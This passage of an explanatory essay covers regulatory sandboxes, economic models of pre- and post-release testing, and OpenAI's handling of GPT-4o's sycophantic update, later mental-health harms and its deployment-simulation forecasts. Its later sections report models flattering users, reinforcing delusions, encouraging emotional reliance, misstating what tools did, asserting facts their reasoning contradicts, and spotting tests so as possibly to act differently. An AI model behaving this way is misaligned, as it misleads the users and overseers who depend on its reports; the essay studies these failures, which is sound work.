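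In a 2022 article in *New Political Economy*, Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska criticize the FCA's sandbox as a form of "riskwashing", in which a regulator's involvement makes a financial product look safer than anyone has shown it to be. Customers and investors reasonably take a product's having been through the sandbox as a sign of safety, when the regulator may have done little more than allow the test. On this view, the regulator also promotes the industry it oversees, which makes it less eager to find faults.

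Cornelli's figures are consistent with the charge that sandboxes give firms unearned credibility on safety, but they don't prove it. Investors may have backed sandbox firms because the firms had learned the rules and were likely to get a licence. Testing the charge would require comparing later complaints, enforcement actions and customer losses at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside. If sandbox firms raised more money but caused just as much harm, the charge would be right.

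There is some more direct evidence of the problem from Utah, where the office at first required companies to display a badge reading "Authorized Legal Services Entity". People running the sandbox told Cornett and colleagues they worried that some companies were using authorisation as a kind of endorsement by the court. In September 2024 the court dropped the badge and told companies instead to display a prominent invitation to complain or give feedback. That is a sensible change, since it removes a claim of approval and might bring in reports.

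Defenders of sandboxes reply that the rules themselves may be doing harm. The Pioneer Institute's *A Better Way to Regulate* cites Homie, a property company and the first firm in Utah's general sandbox. State law stopped estate agencies from owning title companies, which check who owns a property before a sale. The sandbox office let Homie own one over regulators' objections and says consumers saved more than $13 million. The institute argues that such a test can show whether a rule protects consumers or only protects established firms from competition.

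The argument is good where the rule is old and nobody has measured its benefits. Lawyers' monopoly on legal advice does harm that complaint files don't record, just as nobody reports the deaths caused by slow drug approval. The Utah office said in 2022 that 17 of the state's 29 counties had fewer than one lawyer per 1,000 people, and that sandbox companies had served clients in 15 of them. IAALS estimates that the sandbox produced between $1.17 and $1.71 of social value for each dollar invested in its first three years.

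The $13 million figure for Homie comes from the sandbox office itself and covers only savings. The rule that keeps an estate agency from owning the firm that checks the title presumably exists because the agency wants the sale to go through. Testing whether it was safe to drop the rule would require checking whether Homie's title checks missed more defects than other firms' did, and such defects may not come to light until the owner tries to sell, years later. Without that comparison, the sandbox results can show only that dropping the rule saved money.

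### Europe's AI sandboxes

The European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, originally required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the deadline to August 2027, as part of a package that also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI. Spain admitted 12 high-risk systems to a pilot sandbox in 2025 and later published guides, based partly on that experience, to help companies comply with the Act.

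The European design gives regulators more safety powers and information than the FCA's did. National authorities must be able to suspend a test if they find significant risks that the company can't adequately reduce. Companies stay liable for damage to others, though they avoid fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith. The authorities must also send EU bodies annual reports that cover incidents and lessons learned, and publish at least summaries of those reports.

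Each company can also leave the sandbox with an official report of what it did there. The Act tells the bodies that later check the product to take the report "positively into account" to speed up approval. This avoids repeating the tests if the authority has already tested the system thoroughly. But if the authority has mostly helped the company understand the law, the report will give the product some of the unearned credibility that Brown and Piroska describe, this time with the regulators who decide whether it can be sold.

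## Economic models of testing first and learning later

Law and habit have mostly determined how much evidence regulators require before a product is sold and how much they leave until afterwards. Economists have built models in which there is a best balance between the two. These models are far simpler than real cases such as ephedra and rofecoxib, but readers can identify the assumption behind a conclusion and ask whether it holds for a particular product.

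### Three cutoffs

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) starts with a planner who wants the best result for society. A product is either good, bringing a benefit for every year on sale, or bad, bringing a loss. The planner doesn't know which, but assigns a probability to the product being good. Testing costs money and yields noisy evidence that raises or lowers that probability.

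The best plan has three cutoffs for the planner's belief that the product is good. During testing, the planner abandons the product if the belief falls to the lowest cutoff and releases it if the belief rises to the highest. After release, evidence keeps arriving, perhaps at a different rate, and the planner permanently withdraws the product if the belief falls to the middle cutoff. Collecting evidence after release has no direct cost, but a bad product does harm in the meantime, so some testing before release is usually worth paying for.

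A planner may therefore be right to leave a product on sale even when confidence in it is too low to have justified releasing it. Before release, the planner can run more tests instead, but after release the only alternative is to withdraw the product permanently.

The withdrawal cutoff has an exact formula. If *q* is the belief, *b* the yearly benefit of a good product and *h* the yearly loss from a bad one, the planner withdraws when

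*q*/(1 − *q*) < (*h*/*b*) × (*R* − 1)/(*R* + 1), where *R* = √(1 + 4*r*/*m*).

Here *r* is the planner's discount rate, and *m* is the speed of learning after release (the average yearly rise, when the product is good, in the logarithm of the odds that it is good). Suppose a bad product does four times as much harm as a good one does good, and *r* is 5%. If nobody learns anything after release, the planner should withdraw the product when the believed probability that it is good is below 80%, the point at which the expected benefit is zero. The cutoff falls to 67% if *m* is 0.025 and to 44% if *m* is 0.16.

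The faster evidence arrives, the longer a planner should tolerate a suspect product, because withdrawing it ends the evidence as well as the harm. Waiting makes sense if next year's data will probably show whether the product is safe. The argument fails if nobody will act on the data.

### What moves the release point

The release cutoff has no such simple formula, but a rough example shows what affects it. Suppose a product has ten useful years. A good product brings a benefit of 1 a year, and a bad one does harm of 4 a year. The planner can refuse the product, release it now, or first run a test that takes a year, costs 0.5 and reveals which kind it is. If the planner releases a bad product now, the harm becomes known after some time on sale, and withdrawing the product may also have a cost.

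The total loss from a bad product, *H*, is the harm done before withdrawal plus the cost of withdrawing. Releasing now is worth 10*q* − (1 − *q*)*H* on average, and testing first is worth 9*q* − 0.5, so releasing now is better when *q* is above (*H* − 0.5)/(*H* + 1).

| Time on sale before the harm comes to light | Cost of withdrawal | Release without the test if the belief is above |
|---|---|---|
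| 6 months | 0 | 50% |
| 1 year | 0 | 70% |
| 1 year | 8 | 88% |
| 3 years | 0 | 88% |
| Never | 0 | 96% |

(Below a belief of about 6%, even the test is not worth its cost.)

Slow discovery and costly withdrawal both raise the release point because both add to *H*. The same standard of proof before sale is therefore unlikely to suit both a harm that shows within weeks, like the clots after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and one that takes years to show, like rofecoxib's heart attacks. The example overstates the value of testing, though, because it assumes that a test always finds the truth, and no practical trial would have revealed the clot risk.

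### Damages, withdrawal orders and approval

In practice, a firm runs the tests and pays for them. Henry and colleagues assume that the firm earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, because customers can't tell them apart. The firm may also not be paid for all the benefits of a good product, as when a vaccine protects people who didn't buy it. Without regulation, such a firm would release the product immediately without testing it and never withdraw it. Henry and colleagues compare three ways of controlling the firm.

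Under liability, the firm pays damages for as long as a bad product stays on sale. If the firm collects all the benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm of a bad one gives it the same incentives as a social planner. If other people get part of the benefit, full damages make the firm give up on promising products, release too late and withdraw too early. Damages should be lower in that case, but even at the best level the firm stops testing too soon and releases too soon.

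A firm ordered to withdraw a product loses its future sales but pays no damages. Success is therefore worth more to the firm than under damages that would lead it to withdraw at the same belief about the product's safety, so it tests more. It always does some testing, because the regulator would immediately pull a product released right at the withdrawal cutoff. When testing is cheap, the firm also releases earlier than under liability.

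Henry and colleagues also consider harms that appear as a single unmistakable event instead of through gradual changes in the evidence. Once the event happens, the firm already owes the damages and gains nothing by withdrawing the product, so someone has to order the withdrawal.

With approval, the regulator sets the cutoffs for release and withdrawal, and the firm decides only how long to keep testing a product that is doing badly. A firm that collects nearly all the benefit persists too long, because it would not bear the harm if a bad product were released. A firm that collects little of the benefit gives up too early. Henry and colleagues conclude that when the benefit to others exceeds a certain level, the regulator should be lenient, setting both cutoffs below the planner's, and should drop liability. Below that level, it should keep the cutoffs at the planner's values and use damages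 to discourage excessive testing.

A "lenient" cutoff here is one below the ideal, and it may still be stricter than what the FDA requires now. The case for lenience also depends on the firm having no other reward for testing. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the government could keep the ideal cutoffs if it could freely subsidise the tests.

Henry and colleagues offer mixed evidence that real regulators follow this pattern. They note that the US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers certify much of their own work, and that Boeing's 737 MAX took 394 days from first flight to certification. But two of those aircraft then crashed, so the example does little to show that lenience was right. In 2008 the US Supreme Court protected the maker of an approved medical device from liability, but in 2009 it ruled that patients could sue the maker of an approved drug. Henry and colleagues'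 model would protect the drug maker, because they class drugs among the products with large benefits to others.

They also assume that everyone sees the test results. The public got to see Merck's files on rofecoxib through lawsuits, so removing liability would have reduced what people learned, a harm that their model can't account for.

### Activities that are expensive to undo

In Henry and colleagues' model, the planner can withdraw a product at no cost. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) assumes instead that undoing an activity is costly and that nobody learns its effects until it has begun. Under these assumptions, a regulator should block an activity beforehand only if it looks harmful on average and undoing it would cost more than a certain amount.

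Suppose an activity lasts five years and is equally likely to bring a benefit of 2 a year or a loss of 3 a year. On average it loses 0.5 a year, so a regulator who could never stop it should refuse it. But if the regulator learns after one year whether the activity is beneficial and can stop it at no cost, allowing it is worth 3.5 on average. The first year brings an average loss of 0.5, and the next four bring an even chance of a benefit of 2 a year. If stopping has a cost, the regulator bears it half the time, so each unit of that cost lowers the average value by 0.5, and the regulator should refuse the activity if stopping it would cost more than 7.

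If stopping costs between 7 and 12, a regulator who had allowed the activity and found it harmful should still stop it, because four more years of the activity would cost 12. That doesn't show the regulator was right to allow it in the first place. A drug company can withdraw a pill at little cost, but a patient with a faulty artificial hip needs another operation. On this reasoning, implants need more evidence before sale than pills do.

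Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for letting an activity start if it is easy to undo. The regulator can let the activity continue if it turns out well and stop it if it turns out badly, so a wider spread of possible outcomes raises the expected benefit.

The threat of reversal may also keep some firms from starting a worthwhile activity, if they expect to gain less from it than society does. To encourage them, the regulator can compensate firms whose activities it stops, commit to a milder standard, or promise not to review the activity later. Other firms will make reversal harder. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a firm able to choose the cost of undoing its activity sets it higher than is good for society. Their example is Facebook, which bought WhatsApp in 2014 with the approval of American and European regulators and later began merging the two systems, making a break-up more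 expensive.

### Firms with no reason to look

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, ask who should search for harm when the regulator can act only after release. In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers, so more investigation makes successful development less likely. Once the product is on sale, the regulator can investigate too. If the regulator learns how harmful the product is, it can ban the product or allow it in return for a fine. If it learns nothing, it can try to ban the product as a precaution.

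They find that any rules that make the regulator's decisions efficient leave the firm with no reason to investigate. When the expected harm is modest, an efficient regulator leaves a product on sale if nobody knows how harmful it is, so evidence can only lead to a fine or a ban for the firm. Metabolife, which withheld thousands of customer complaints, was in roughly that position.

When the expected harm is large, an efficient regulator bans products whose harm is unknown. The regulator in this model, however, cares about consumers and ignores profits, so it investigates hard enough only if the fine transfers the firm's whole profit to consumers. With that fine, the firm gains nothing by proving that its product's harm is tolerable, even if the proof would prevent a ban.

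The firm will look for harm only if the rules make the regulator less effective. The regulator must be able to ban products without proof of harm, and its fines must leave the firm some profit. In most of the cases that Figueroa and colleagues calculate, it also needs a smaller investigation budget than would otherwise be best. These measures work only if the expected harm exceeds the benefit to consumers.

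In their numerical examples, a small increase in expected harm sharply changes how much the firm spends on looking for harm. The product's total benefit is 2, half of it going to consumers. When the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its resources on looking for harm, but getting it to do so would distort the regulator's decisions too much, so the best available rules leave it spending nothing. When the expected harm is 1.65, the distortion is worth accepting, and the firm spends 38%.

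Premarket approval avoids the problem because a firm without evidence earns nothing. Figueroa and colleagues find that the firm then searches for evidence more than it should, which takes effort away from developing the product. This tradeoff may be worthwhile, since the firm usually understands its product earlier and better than anyone else.

### Can anyone learn about a harm without using the product?

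These economists disagree most sharply about AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend adopting AI gradually. In their model, AI raises economic growth in every sector that uses it, but it may lead to a "disaster", such as pervasive disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. If the disaster happens, some sectors cannot go back to the old technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. If it struck, half of the sectors using AI would be unable to stop. The 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The best path for adoption starts slowly and speeds up as this risk falls, reaching every sector in about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to growth and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. Better technology should spread more slowly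 because its misuse does more damage, though this reverses for sectors where the possible damage is small compared with output. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting these results because nobody knows the true values.

Firms bear only part of the damage AI causes, so they adopt it too fast. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can always improve on this outcome by keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors for a time. They call this policy a regulatory sandbox, although in their version firms in safer sectors can use AI freely and the government doesn't choose particular firms to take part.

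In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) points to the assumption behind this advice. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence of danger arrives at the same rate however many sectors use AI. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning through use, in which wider adoption makes a harm more likely to be detected.

His model has two periods. In this example, full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Under learning through use, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the level of use as a share of full use. Under lab learning, the laboratory has a 50% chance of finding it. The table gives the best level of use in the first period.

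| Chance that AI is harmful | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | 69% | Full | None |
| 27% | Full | 45% | None | None |
| 30% | Full | None | None | None |

Without any learning, the planner would adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 25%. If learning requires use and society can reverse course, Gans finds that full adoption is best at higher risks too, here up to about 39%, because the planner accepts an expected loss at first to learn whether AI is harmful. If adoption is permanent but society can learn in the laboratory, waiting is best at all three levels of risk. If adoption is permanent and learning requires use, a partial release is often best, because it provides some information while limiting the amount of adoption that society can't reverse.

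So the two sides disagree about facts that vary from one harm to another. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but doubts that they can predict how people will change their behaviour around AI. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that if language models harm students' learning, it may be impossible to remove them from schools. Gans thinks that AI could demotivate students at first and help them later, which a short trial would miss. If both are right, schools belong in the column for irreversible learning through use, where neither a rush nor a complete halt is usually best.

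Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then use the results of any trial to release the system or withdraw it. They find that taxing the expected harm cannot do as well, partly because regulators can't see how risky developers believe their own systems to be.

### What the models leave out

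Most of these models leave out concealment. Figueroa and colleagues say that if firms could hide what they found, regulators would become more suspicious, and that this could make firms look for harm either more or less. In Malladi's *Judged in Hindsight* (2020), firms can choose to report only their successful trials, and the regulator expects the press and politicians to judge every decision once the truth is out. The regulator grants partial or delayed approval even when no new information is coming, because this limits the blame whichever way the product turns out. She may even give some approval to a firm that shows her nothing. This could explain why sandboxes are popular with regulators who collect little evidence from them, and it means that a limited release does not prove that anyone is learning from it.

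Most of the models also include only one firm. When Figueroa and colleagues add a second, each firm spends less on looking for harm than a monopolist would, for fear of losing the market. In their example, a monopolist spends 47.5% of its resources on this search. Two rivals spend nothing on it if the firm that puts more into development nearly always wins. If luck matters a lot, they spend 31% each, and the chance that at least one of them finds the harm is 52%, slightly higher than the monopolist's. But that advantage depends on both firms publishing their findings and on the findings applying to both products.

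The most serious omission is harm that no one records. In both Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's, a lack of reported harm counts as evidence of safety, which is right only if any harm would probably have come to light. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a product is dangerous. If a year of sales would have a 90% chance of revealing the danger, a year with no reported harm lowers the 20% to about 2%. If the chance of revealing it is 10%, the same year lowers the 20% only to about 18%. Merrell's representative made the mistake of being reassured by a lack of reported harm from thalidomide when harm was unlikely to have come to light.

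Poor records also weaken the case for learning through use. Gans assumes that full use is certain to reveal a harm within one period. In the example above, full adoption at a 30% risk is worthwhile only if the chance of revealing the harm in that period is at least 47%. Where use reveals as little as it did with European stents, the planner in the example should refuse full adoption.

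## GPT-4o's flattery and the attempt to predict behaviour before release

Some AI companies defend early release much as Gans defends learning through use. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases models early and often, studies how people use them, and applies the lessons to the next model.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, explains the reasoning. If AI advanced in one sudden leap, developers would learn little from today's systems about the decisive one, and could only practise by treating each new system with exaggerated caution. OpenAI says it did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator that it held back at first for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI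 accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, and says it might then limit them to trusted users or release only tools the models had made.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that this favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. American law puts a similar burden of proof on the FDA for dietary supplements. Brundage also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. In 2019 the company released GPT-2 in successively larger versions, so its older approach was arguably also iterative deployment, with more caution at each step. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the document was strong given its assumptions, but he disagreed with several of them.

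OpenAI's argument works only if the next model is similar enough to the current one for the lessons to carry over, and if somebody notices the harm the current model does. Within weeks, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, tested the second condition.

### What OpenAI checked before the update

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its replies also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

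A change in training probably caused the flattery. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, the developer scores them with several reward signals, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

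The company ran four kinds of check before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Hands-on sessions with expert staff ("vibe checks") | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
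| A trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked it and were likelier to come back daily |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

The safety result and the figures on returning users come from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Their account differs from OpenAI's on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on sessions and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users, and that staff opened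 an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, managers put users' preferences ahead of the testers' unease, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The user trial missed the flattery because it recorded only whether people liked the model, just as a trial of ephedra would miss its harms if it counted only repeat purchases. The trial's size wasn't the problem. Small trials miss rare harms, but this fault appeared in ordinary replies, and a reader scoring a few hundred of them for flattery would probably have seen it.

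A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. The company could have cheaply run a sycophancy test before launch, and it hurried to finish one afterwards.

### Withdrawal within days

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

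The whole episode lasted about five days, compared with six weeks for the first official action on Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they all received the same change within two days. They could compare the replies with those of the week before and post the silliest ones. OpenAI could also reverse the change on its own servers, without recalling anything from customers. For a conspicuous fault like this, iterative deployment worked about as well as its defenders could hope, though a test before release would have spared users the exposure.

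The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI made a version from late March the default again for hundreds of millions of people because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. But that version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said were too sycophantic.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavioural problems block a launch, and to consider adding a stage in which volunteers would try a model before release. It also promised to announce even small updates, which it had not done in April.

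### The harm that few users posted about

Some people came to believe that ChatGPT was revealing hidden truths to them, or came to depend on it in a crisis. These harms took far longer to surface than the flattery.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI staff debate the risks to vulnerable users of Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology |
| Autumn 2024 | OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study the emotional effects of ChatGPT |
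| March 2025 | Altman and colleagues receive strange emails from users who feel that ChatGPT understands them as no person has |
| June 2025 | The *New York Times* reports on users who lost touch with reality after long conversations |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself in April, sue OpenAI. GPT-5, a less flattering model, becomes the default |
| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its first estimates of how many users show signs of distress |
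| November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits follow. The *New York Times* has found nearly 50 mental health crises, with nine people hospitalised and three dead |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue |

The June 2025 report prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy, so for a time policy researchers relied on journalists for their cases. OpenAI had no legal duty to report the March emails, since American laws on reporting AI incidents came later.

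OpenAI had a better source of information than any drug regulator, because its servers held the text of users' conversations. But in early 2025 its investigators searched them for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, not for signs of self-harm or distress. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at the company during the Replika debate, told the *Times* that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

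This harm was hard to notice for several reasons. It affected a small enough share of users that someone who knew a few hundred of them might well know nobody affected. The conversations were private. People who believe that a chatbot has shown them the secret of the universe don't think of this as a side effect and are unlikely to complain. Relatives who noticed something could easily blame an illness, drugs or loneliness. Raine died in the same month as the flattery update, but the public learned about his conversations with ChatGPT only when his parents sued four months later.

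After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Its tests had looked mostly at single answers to dangerous questions.

### How many users were in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. There is some overlap between the groups. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

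Detecting such rare cases is hard. OpenAI estimates that about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, though it warns that small changes in method can alter its figures a great deal. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. In a million messages, it would flag 90 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

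OpenAI gave no background rate, so the figures also don't measure how much harm ChatGPT caused. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia. The 0.07% figure, about 1 user in 1,400, could occur even if ChatGPT had no effect on anybody, but it could also include many thousands of people whom the chatbot made worse.

OpenAI could find out whether a new version increases signs of distress more easily than a drug company could detect a similar side effect. It already gives new versions to randomly chosen users, and it could count signs of distress in each group as well as thumbs-up ratings. If a new version raised the rate of distress from 0.07% to 0.077%, OpenAI would need about 2.4 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Almost no drug trial could enrol that many people, but it is less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly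 users.

OpenAI reported that 92% of its October model's answers met the company's standard on a test of over 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the August version. The test used cases that earlier models handled badly, so OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't describe ordinary traffic. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o counted 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Seven months after the emails to Altman, the company also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the tests it runs before every release.

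### What researchers could establish

OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. But lonely or troubled people may use it more, and 981 people are too few to show much about a condition that affects 1 user in 1,400.

Clinical evidence on chatbots and delusions is at about the stage that evidence on ephedra had reached in the mid-1990s. The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, June 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot's replies appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. It includes excerpts from the conversations, which doctors had rarely seen because most earlier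 accounts came from the news media. The man had also taken drugs that can cause psychosis on their own, so the case shows how the chatbot's replies reinforced his delusions but not whether he would have recovered sooner without the chatbot.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 relevant articles. Those on psychosis propose links between chatbot use and delusions, such as chatbots reinforcing a user's existing delusions. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, another 2026 review, the evidence cannot yet establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

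The courts may produce more evidence, as they did with rofecoxib. The eight states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, and cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of making users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They want penalties and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections.

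### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Since those episodes OpenAI has developed a test that tries to forecast what a model will do to ordinary users before any of them have it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
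2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another AI model label each reply, using a fixed set of instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same labelling on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The method deals with a problem that drug trials don't have. AI models can often tell a test from real use and may behave differently, while a pill works the same way in or out of a trial. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it classified 99% to 100% of the traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

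Researchers tried the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which consists of real prompts that had drawn bad answers in the past and covers nine of the 20 categories. In 13 cases in those categories, the rate of misbehaviour rose or fell at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the existing test in seven (54%). Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had given bad answers on the test, so it predicted no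 change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16, which is a narrower lead.

The forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which is less impressive than it sounds. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates.

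Williams and colleagues had publicly predicted that the simulation would beat that simple forecast for GPT-5.4, but it did not (*p* = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse overall. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine where the rate changed less. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, so a developer can't trust the simulation only for those.

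| Bad replies per 100,000 | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts while its reasoning indicates they are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
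| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The method did best in the first two rows and worst on calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The simulation forecast a sharp fall in calculator hacking, but the real rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to the replay, which ran the model through different software from live ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed the software mismatch, and that with a perfect replay the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

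The last two rows concern the slower harm of 2025. The simulation predicted slightly less encouragement of emotional reliance, but the real rate rose two and a half times. The 92% figure reflects neither miss because the existing test doesn't cover these categories. The simulation may have missed because it regenerates only a single reply. A model that encourages attachment will shape a conversation over many turns, but in the replay the earlier turns came from the old model. However, Williams and colleagues also replayed several turns and found no meaningful improvement, so the software may be a cause here as well.

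The team also registered only a first set of these forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. It improved the method in April 2026, after release but before anyone had looked at the results. The first set was not more accurate than the previous model's rates either.

### What the replay cannot see

Deployment simulation tests a model before release, but it depends on conversations from earlier releases. The makers of RotaTeq and Rotarix similarly knew how large a trial to run because RotaShield had already injured infants. OpenAI could not have simulated the first release of ChatGPT in 2022, because there were no conversations to replay. Forecasts are more accurate when the records are more recent. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. Outside auditors can still use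 WildChat without OpenAI's permission, and forecasts based on it correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

Old conversations can't show what people will do with abilities that the old model lacked. Williams and colleagues studied closely related releases, and they warn against assuming that the method would work between models that differ more. People's habits can also change without a large change in the model. OpenAI said after the flattery episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, so replaying 2024 conversations would have under-represented the users most at risk in 2025.

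The method counts bad replies rather than injured people. Someone may lose sleep, leave a job or stop seeing friends even if no single reply would count as bad. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and argues that the risk rarely appears at one tipping point. To detect such gradual harm, OpenAI would have to follow consenting users over time and ask how they were doing.

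Rare misbehaviour also cannot be detected reliably. After GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, assuming it would spot any that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour expected to occur 20 times would occur fewer than ten times in only about 1 in 200 such samples, so the lowest rate the search could reliably detect was 20 in 700,000, or about 0.003%. A behaviour just below that rate would still occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies. For behaviour already on the list, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

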